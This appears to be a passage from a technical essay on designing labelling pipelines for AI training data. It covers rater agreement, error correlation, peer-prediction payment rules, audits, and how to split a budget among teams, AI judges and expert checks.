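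Low agreement often means careless work or unclear instructions. In the study by Rädsch and colleagues, a fifth of the Mechanical Turk work was spam, which a comparison between raters would soon expose. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently, and another said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Such conditions would probably lower both agreement and accuracy, so a developer who took every low agreement score as a sign of independence between raters would keep many bad labels.

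Consistency is also valuable in itself when a model must learn one rule. If half the raters use one threshold for refusing requests and half use another, equally reasonable one, the model gets conflicting signals even though no rater has made a factual error.

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) argue in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* for a single detailed guideline that annotators refine over several rounds of discussion. In six text-classification tasks from management research, refined guidelines raised the kappa between a language model's labels and human reference labels by 0.1 to 0.5, compared with guidelines written in one pass. Agreement among experts was also 0.1 to 0.4 higher than among crowd workers.

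Cheng and colleagues warn that labels can agree more with a reference without becoming more accurate. If a doubtful case is settled wrongly in discussion and the reference labels follow that decision, kappa will still rise. Refining a guideline until everyone agrees therefore makes most sense for questions the developer is entitled to decide, such as which requests a model should refuse. It is riskier for questions of fact, such as how long cooked rice keeps.

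### What to measure besides agreement

The most direct replacement for agreement scores is accuracy on items with reference labels, which managers mix in with ordinary work. In one of Amazon's examples, a task contains 20 photos, of which 5 have known answers, and the worker must get at least 4 of the 5 right. A test with so few items is noisy. A rater who is right 80% of the time fails it 26% of the time, and one who guesses between two options passes it 19% of the time. Pooling results from many tasks reduces this noise, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that reference items are often easier than ordinary ones. If their answers came from an earlier majority vote, raters also score higher by repeating the majority's mistakes.

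A developer with several teams or vendors can report agreement within teams separately from agreement between them. This requires an overlap set like the one for measuring a vendor effect, but no reference labels. If every rater errs with probability p on two-way choices, the formula for agreement gives

agreement within teams − agreement between teams = 2p(1−p)(ρw − ρb)

where ρw and ρb are the error correlations within and between teams. If agreement is 84% within teams and 68% between them, and raters are wrong on 20% of items, the correlation is 0.5 higher within teams. A single pooled score would hide this gap.

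The gap has other possible causes. If raters are right on 90% of items in one team and 70% in the other, and all their errors are independent, agreement averages 70% within teams and 66% between them. Teams that have drifted towards different definitions will also show a gap. An error that every team shares raises agreement both within and between teams, so it can go unnoticed.

A developer can distinguish momentary slips from settled habits by showing raters some of the same items again, preferably weeks later and mixed in with new ones, because raters who remember an item will look more consistent than they are. Suppose raters are right on 80% of items and agree with one another on 68%. If all their errors are slips, each rater will also match their own earlier labels on only 68% of items, and more time per item might help. If all their errors come from personal habits, they will match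 their own labels every time, and training is more likely to help. Repeat ratings don't show whether a habit is shared, because a rater who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent whether or not the rest of the team does the same.

When a product's own users supply the preferences, the developer can't choose the items or ask for repeats. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead show users answers from two models of different strength and estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from

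P(user prefers the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer it. If μ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 70% of the time has an η of 1, and one who chooses it half the time has an η of 0. Training only on labels from attentive users improved the resulting models in their experiments. But the method selects people by how often they give the expected answer. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive, and a careful user with unusual tastes may look careless.

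A developer can measure error correlation (ρ) itself on items that several raters have labelled and an expert has audited. Among 400 such items, two raters who are each wrong on 80 should both be wrong on about 16 if their errors are independent and on about 48 if ρ is 0.5. The expert's own mistakes distort this measurement. If the expert errs independently on 5% of items, two raters with independent errors and 80% accuracy will appear to have a correlation of about 0.10, because both seem wrong whenever they are right and the expert is wrong. If the expert makes the same mistakes as the raters, the correlation will look too low. A low ρ does not show that raters are accurate, since people who click at random also have a ρ of zero, so the developer should report it together with the accuracy of individual raters and of the combined label.

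### Paying for informative labels

Peer prediction, which the earlier method for detecting copied chatbot answers builds on, can also determine raters' pay. It compares raters' labels with one another and needs no reference labels. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters when they match, so they can earn the maximum by always choosing the first answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this loophole for two-way labels with the rule

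reward = A − B

Each rater earns A − B per item. A is 1 if two raters agree on an item they both labelled, and 0 otherwise. B is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each chose each label on other items. If everyone always chooses the first answer, A and B are both 1 and nobody earns anything. Random clicking also earns nothing on average. Raters who are right 80% of the time with independent errors earn an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per item, and the developer can scale the payment up to compensate for the effort of reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest labelling is then an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to depart from it, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

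The rule requires each rater to label several items without knowing whose labels the developer will compare with theirs. The proof also assumes that raters agree only because they observe the same truth. The correlated raters in the earlier table break that assumption. They would earn 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34 per item, almost twice as much as the independent raters, although their majority label is less accurate.

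Paying raters only for exact matches can also encourage misreporting on rating scales. A rater who gives an essay 1 out of 5 can expect a colleague to give it 1 or 2, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this with a rule called Correlated Agreement, which counts two ratings as agreement if that pair occurs on the same item more often than chance would produce.

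Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition under which exact matching works held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Preference scales like NVIDIA's would probably fail it too. Correlated Agreement works for such scales, but a developer who doesn't already know which ratings tend to occur together has to learn this from the raters' reports. The number of items that guarantees a reliable result grows with the cube of the number of possible ratings.

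*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) classes output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Correlated Agreement as peer agreement mechanisms. All three can reward a shared error, because a cue that misleads every rater also makes their labels predictable from one another. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss "unintended signals", such as the length of an essay. Honest grading is safe under their rule only if it earns more than grading by any such cue would.

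In preference labelling, raters could easily earn more by choosing the longer answer than by reading carefully. Suppose they all do this, and the longer answer appears first half the time. They always agree, chance agreement is 50%, and each earns 0.50 per item, compared with 0.18 for careful reading, which takes much longer.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no rule can rule this out if it pays raters based only on their reports and needs no advance knowledge of how their judgements vary. Such a rule can't distinguish reports about quality from reports about a cue that takes less effort to judge but has the same statistical pattern. Both earn the same reward, so raters are better off if they all report the cue. Gao and colleagues also note that people in peer prediction experiments reported truthfully in three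 studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

A developer who suspects that raters are relying on a particular cue can adjust for it. For length, the developer could calculate B separately for comparisons in which the first answer is longer and those in which it is shorter. Within each group, raters who only look at length would then agree by chance every time and earn nothing, while careful raters would still earn about 0.18. The developer has to identify the cue in advance, so this adjustment doesn't protect against a mistake that nobody has noticed.

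Spot checks don't require such a guess. Gao and colleagues propose comparing a random share of labels with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat rate for the rest. Suppose a rater receives a $5 bonus for matching the evaluator on a checked item. Careful reading matches 80% of the time and choosing the longer answer matches 53%, as in the earlier audit example, so careful reading earns an average of $1.35 more per checked item. If the rater would want 20 cents per item for the extra effort, checking 15% of items is enough to make careful reading worthwhile.

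Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to spot checks doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any of the widely applicable rules they examined. When raters are paid a flat rate, the checks only have to make effort worthwhile for one rater at a time, but under peer prediction they also have to outweigh what raters gain by following the same cue as everyone else.

The proof counts trusted labels but treats rewards as free, an assumption that suits course grades better than cash bonuses. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale of crowdsourcing. If the expert shares the raters' preference for long answers, the bonus will also reward that preference.

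## Choosing a combination on a fixed budget

Every dollar a developer spends on a second team, a critic or an audit is a dollar less for ordinary labels. Extra teams and vendors are the easiest to compare with extra labels, because the formula for the effective number of raters covers both. The version used earlier for several vendors implies that, with K teams of m raters per item, the variance of the average score is

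Var(mean) = σ²[1 + (m−1)ρw + (K−1)mρb] / (Km)

where ρw and ρb are again the error correlations within and between teams. With illustrative values of 0.4 for ρw and 0.1 for ρb, six raters are worth:

| Source of the six raters | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|
| One team of six | 2.0 |
| Two teams of three | 2.9 |
| Three teams of two | 3.3 |
| Six separately managed raters | 4.0 |

Rearranging the formula shows what the money buys:

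Var(mean)/σ² = ρb + (ρw − ρb)/K + (1 − ρw)/(Km)

Adding labels from the same teams reduces only the last term, while adding teams also reduces the middle term. Neither reduces ρb, which falls only if the developer removes a cause of error that all the teams share.

A shared cause of error can also cancel the benefit of separate teams. Suppose the developer hires three teams of two and shows everyone the same model's draft. If this raises ρb to 0.34, the correlation that a shared draft produced in an earlier example, the six raters are worth 2.2 independent ones instead of 3.3. For plain comparisons, hiding the draft costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do that before paying for a second team.

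### When another team stops paying

Each team also has a fixed cost for its guideline, pilot and training. Suppose a developer has $120,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or $12 per comparison, and each label costs $1. If the fixed cost is $20,000 per team, or $2 per comparison, the developer can buy ten labels per comparison from one team or two from each of three teams. The table gives the effective number of raters for several fixed costs, with the same correlations as before.

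| Teams | $10,000 per team | $20,000 per team | $30,000 per team | $50,000 per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Too expensive |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| 6 | 4.0 | Too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive |

If each team costs $20,000, the developer should hire three. At $50,000, the developer should hire only one, because two would leave money for only two labels per comparison. Larger projects can afford more teams because they spread each team's cost over more comparisons. With five times as many comparisons and five times the budget, a $50,000 team would add only $1 per comparison, and the first column would apply.

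Designers of clinical trials face the same choice when they decide how many therapy groups to run and how many patients to put in each. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, give the best group size for a trial in which patients' outcomes are correlated within groups but not between them. Allowing for correlation between teams as well, their formula becomes

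best m = √[(c/s) × (1 − ρw)/(ρw − ρb)]

where c is the fixed cost of a team per item and s is the cost of a label. With c = $2 and s = $1, this gives √(2 × 0.6/0.3) = 2, which matches the three teams of two in the table. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so a developer with more money should hire more teams of the same size, not larger teams.

Developers rarely know the correlations in advance. Candel and van Breukelen recommend the design that performs best under the worst plausible values, since this guarantees a minimum precision. If ρb could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the worst case is 0.3. At that value, if a team costs $20,000, two teams are worth 2.35 independent raters and three are worth 2.31, so two is the better choice under this rule.

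They also describe the alternative of staying as close as possible to the best design over the whole range. This favours three teams, which are at most about 2% less precise than the best choice, whereas two could be 8% less precise. But if the gap between ρw and ρb were only 0.05, a second team would barely raise the effective number, from 2.17 to 2.22.

The developer could also spend the money on labelling more comparisons. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict the votes of a larger panel. In one dataset of emotion labels, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. In simulations, spreading a fixed budget evenly across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

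The target in those tests was the panel's own votes, so an error that most of the panel shared counted as correct. For training data, a developer could still follow the advice by buying one label for most comparisons and assigning the comparisons to teams at random, so that no single team's habits would dominate the data. The developer would need labels from several teams only on a smaller overlap set, to measure the correlations, and on test items, where each label matters more.

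### A weaker rater or a second copy of a good one

As with vendors, a less accurate rater can be worth adding if their errors are more independent. Suppose one rater's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging in an equally accurate teammate whose errors have a 0.4 correlation with the first rater's lowers the variance to 0.70. An outsider whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would achieve the same reduction with an error variance of 1.55.

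The developer can tolerate an even weaker outsider by giving that person's scores less weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining predictions, traces the standard method to Bates and Granger (1969), who chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased raters with error standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ, the best weight for the second rater is

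w2 = (σ1² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

With this weighting, the outsider does at least as well as the teammate if the outsider's error variance is no more than about 1.77. If the outsider's variance is 4, the best weight is only 17% and the combined variance falls by 14%, compared with 30% for the teammate. If the outsider's correlation with the first rater were also 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best weight would be zero. In general, a weaker rater should get a positive weight only when ρ is less than σ1/σ2.

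The balance also depends on how many raters the developer can afford. Suppose skilled raters' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, while weaker raters' errors have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. The average of n raters then has an error variance of 0.4 + 0.6/n for the skilled group and 0.2 + 1.8/n for the weaker one. If the groups are the same size, the skilled group is more precise with fewer than six raters, and the weaker group is more precise with more than six. More generally, *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, and the type with the least shared error should dominate large ones.

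When an adjudicator settles disagreements, a more independent second rater can lead to more errors. Suppose the first rater is wrong on 15% of two-way choices. The first rater and a teammate with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.4 would both be wrong on 7.4% of items. With an outsider who is wrong on 30% of items and has a correlation of 0.1, that figure would fall to 6.1%. However, the outsider would disagree with the first rater on 33% of items, compared with 15% for the teammate. If the adjudicator is wrong on more than about 7% of disputed items, the extra disputes introduce more errors than the outsider's independence prevents.

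Adding members to a panel of AI judges can help or hurt. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of items, while the panel of nine was right on only 77.7%. But the panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, though it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. A developer should therefore compare a proposed panel with its best member before paying for the others.

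*CoEval* (2026) weights each judge by how much it agrees with the others, to limit the harm from poor judges. With six judges that gave random scores added to a panel of four, the weighted panel's accuracy score was 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a plain average. The method has the same weakness as selecting human raters by agreement, and *CoEval* acknowledges that it is safe only to the extent that the judges' errors are independent.

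### Deciding what to buy after each label

The calculations so far fix the number of labels in advance. A developer can instead look at the labels collected for an item and decide whether another is worth buying. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this when raters may share a bias.

The method starts with a label for a two-way choice, such as which of two answers is better. It tracks two things that nobody can observe directly: whether the label is right, and whether a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, is affecting the people or models who review it. The developer then has five choices:

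- accept the label
- have another reviewer inspect it and pass or fail it
- get a fresh label, which replaces the current one if they differ
- send the item to an arbitrator, whose decision is final
- leave the item unresolved.

Repeated inspection can make a developer more confident in a wrong label. Suppose unbiased reviewers pass 73% of correct labels and 27% of wrong ones. When a bias is active and favours the wrong label, they pass that label 73% of the time too. The developer initially gives the label a 70% chance of being right and the bias a 25% chance of being active. Seven of ten reviewers then pass the label.

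If the developer treats the ten verdicts as independent evidence, the estimated probability that the label is right rises from 70% to 99%. JABER gives 87% because it also accounts for the possibility that the label is wrong and the bias explains the passes. If reviewers keep passing the label at the same rate, JABER's estimate will stay close to 87.5% however many inspections are added, because a wrong label that the bias favors and a correct label without the bias produce the same verdicts. Yang and colleagues prove that when the bias is strong enough for reviewers to pass a wrong label more often than they fail it, a method that ignores the bias will eventually give a probability close to 100% that the label is right.

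A fresh label can resolve this uncertainty if the bias affects it less. With the values in one of the paper's examples, a fresh label would agree with a correct label 77% of the time but with a wrong label favored by the bias only 40% of the time. A fresh label costs more than an inspection, so JABER calculates the possible results of several further steps and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss includes the cost of each check and a penalty for a wrong or unresolved label.

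For this, JABER has to store the probability of every combination of the two hidden states. Suppose the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. If the bias is probably active only when the label is wrong, inspections provide little information and buying a fresh label is better. If the bias is probably active only when the label is right, inspections are informative and cost less than a fresh label. The two separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to choose the best action.

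### How much JABER saves

The main savings come from simulations in which the method was given the true parameters, including how strongly the bias affected each kind of check. When a wrong final label cost 80 times as much as an inspection, JABER's expected loss across 25 settings was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that stored the two probabilities separately. The saving ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%. In a separate simulation, planning several steps ahead reduced the loss by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead.

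Developers would have to estimate these parameters, so Yang and colleagues repeated some simulations with the bias strengths wrong by 20% or the initial bias probabilities wrong by 40%. The median increase in loss was 0.17% and the largest was 4.19%, so moderate mistakes did little harm. The method still needs a list of possible biases and some idea of which label each would favour. A developer might not have this information for a gap in a guideline that nobody has noticed.

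A lower loss doesn't always mean fewer wrong labels. In one simulation with a smaller penalty for errors, JABER accepted every label immediately and 30% were wrong, while the version with separate probabilities wrongly accepted 17.8%. Accepting every label gave a lower loss because checking would have added more to the loss than the errors it prevented. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty the developer sets for a wrong label.

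Yang and colleagues also tested the method with real language models on 40 factual claims from the FEVER dataset, after estimating the parameters from 16 other claims. The models that inspected and relabelled the test claims received a possibly misleading background account, while the arbitrator did not. JABER's final labels were all correct. Its losses were 2.67% lower than those of the version with separate probabilities and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning, but both of those also made no errors. The method that ignored shared bias mislabelled one claim.

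This is weak evidence for deciding after each label, because a sequence of checks that JABER's model selected in advance produced identical results. JABER also did worse in some comparisons. Under one set of lower penalties, its loss was 19.33% higher than that of the version with separate probabilities. All the reviewers were language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method would work with people.

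Another of the paper's datasets, LLMBar, is closer to preference labelling because it compares AI judges' choices with human preferences. On its deliberately misleading examples, follow-up judgements supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5%. The follow-ups therefore gave almost no information about which choices were right, and accepting the first choice was cheaper than buying more judgements. A developer could run the same check on a few hundred items with reference labels before paying for repeated reviews.

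### Other ways to divide a labelling budget

Many recent methods spend more on items whose first labels look doubtful. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* collects cheap labels from crowd workers or AI judges and buys expert labels for difficult items, such as those on which the cheap labels disagree. *TRAE* (2026), which labels company reports on environmental and social issues, accepts a label if several AI agents agree and are confident, and sends other items for more reasoning or to an expert. Requiring full agreement as well as high confidence made the confidence scores more accurate.

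Like audits, such rules miss errors that all the judges share unless an expert also checks some of the unanimous items. JABER instead treats agreement as weaker evidence when it detects a possible bias.

Other methods limit the overall error rate. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) spends most of the expert budget on items where a model is least certain. Its guarantee holds even if the model's uncertainty scores are poor, though it then saves less money. *HyPAC* (2026) sends each item to a weak model, a strong model or a person, and aims for the lowest cost that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. These guarantees can protect a developer from mistakes that the models share, but not from mistakes in the human labels used to check the models.

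Some methods choose annotation sources by price and quality. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) divides the budget according to each source's measured bias, variability and cost. In a test on educational data, it relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, which had low bias for its price. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, 2025) chooses a subset of models for each item and takes a weighted vote. It matched or beat a vote among all the models at a lower cost, but it uses no reference labels, so it cannot directly detect an error that all the models make.

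In *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba estimate how accurate each person and model will be on each task, then assign tasks within limits on how many each annotator can take. This could help a developer whose few specialists can label only some of the items. But accuracy estimates alone don't show which sources would make the same mistake.

Model labels are now so cheap that price hardly limits how many a developer can buy. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 530 human labels cost $44 and about 25,000 model labels cost $29. With three of the four base models tested, a classifier trained on the model labels outperformed one trained on the full set of human labels, which cost $316. For tasks like this, a developer might buy model labels for most items and use people mainly to find the models' shared errors.

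### The five designs compared

A developer can also spend part of the budget on a critic or an audit. In the $120,000 example with three teams of two, if an expert charges $10 per comparison, an audit of 400 comparisons would cost $4,000. Buying fewer ordinary labels to pay for it would lower the effective number of raters by only about 2%. The developer could then use the audit's reference labels to estimate ρw and ρb and decide whether to keep the third team.

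Having a critic read all 10,000 comparisons at $1 each would cost $10,000. If the critic challenged 15% of the labels, the expert would have to settle 1,500 disputes at $10 each, bringing the total to $25,000, which is more than the fixed cost of a team. The developer could spend less by using the critic only on subjects where wrong labels do the most harm, or where the audit found many errors.

The value of a second team or vendor is hardest to predict, because few datasets identify two groups of raters who labelled the same items. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examines one that does. Each group's average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83), yet the same AI judge appeared to agree strongly with one group and not at all with the other. The groups were clearly measuring different things, but the data were not enough to determine which was right or why they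 differed.

In the table, "evidence" refers to how well each design is known to reduce or reveal shared errors.

| Design | Cause of shared error it removes | Causes it leaves | Consistency | Throughput | Agreement scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Gaps in a single guideline | Items that are hard under every guideline; flaws in the common statement | Guidelines may drift apart | Each team needs a guideline, pilot and training | Usually fall between teams | Strong theory and experiments in software; indirect for labels |
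| Several vendors | Habits from one workforce or its training | The client's guideline; raters who work for both vendors | Vendors may differ in strictness | Each vendor needs a contract, pilot and calibration | Usually fall between vendors | Weak; labels differ, but the correlation gap is unmeasured |
| Blind labelling | Mistakes copied from a draft | Shared guideline and training; secret chatbot use | Labels may vary more | Small cost for comparisons, larger for marking or typing | Usually fall | Strong that drafts make labels alike; mixed on accuracy |
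| Raters who find fault | Agreement that nobody challenges | Errors the critic also misses | Adjudicators spoil some correct labels | Extra reading, plus adjudication of false alarms | Unchanged if objections are stored separately | Moderate for factual claims; little for preferences |
| Expert audit | None directly; it reveals errors that remain | Errors outside the sample; errors the expert shares | Little effect unless relabelling follows | A few hundred expert labels for an overall error rate | No direct effect | Strong in official statistics; depends on the expert for preferences |
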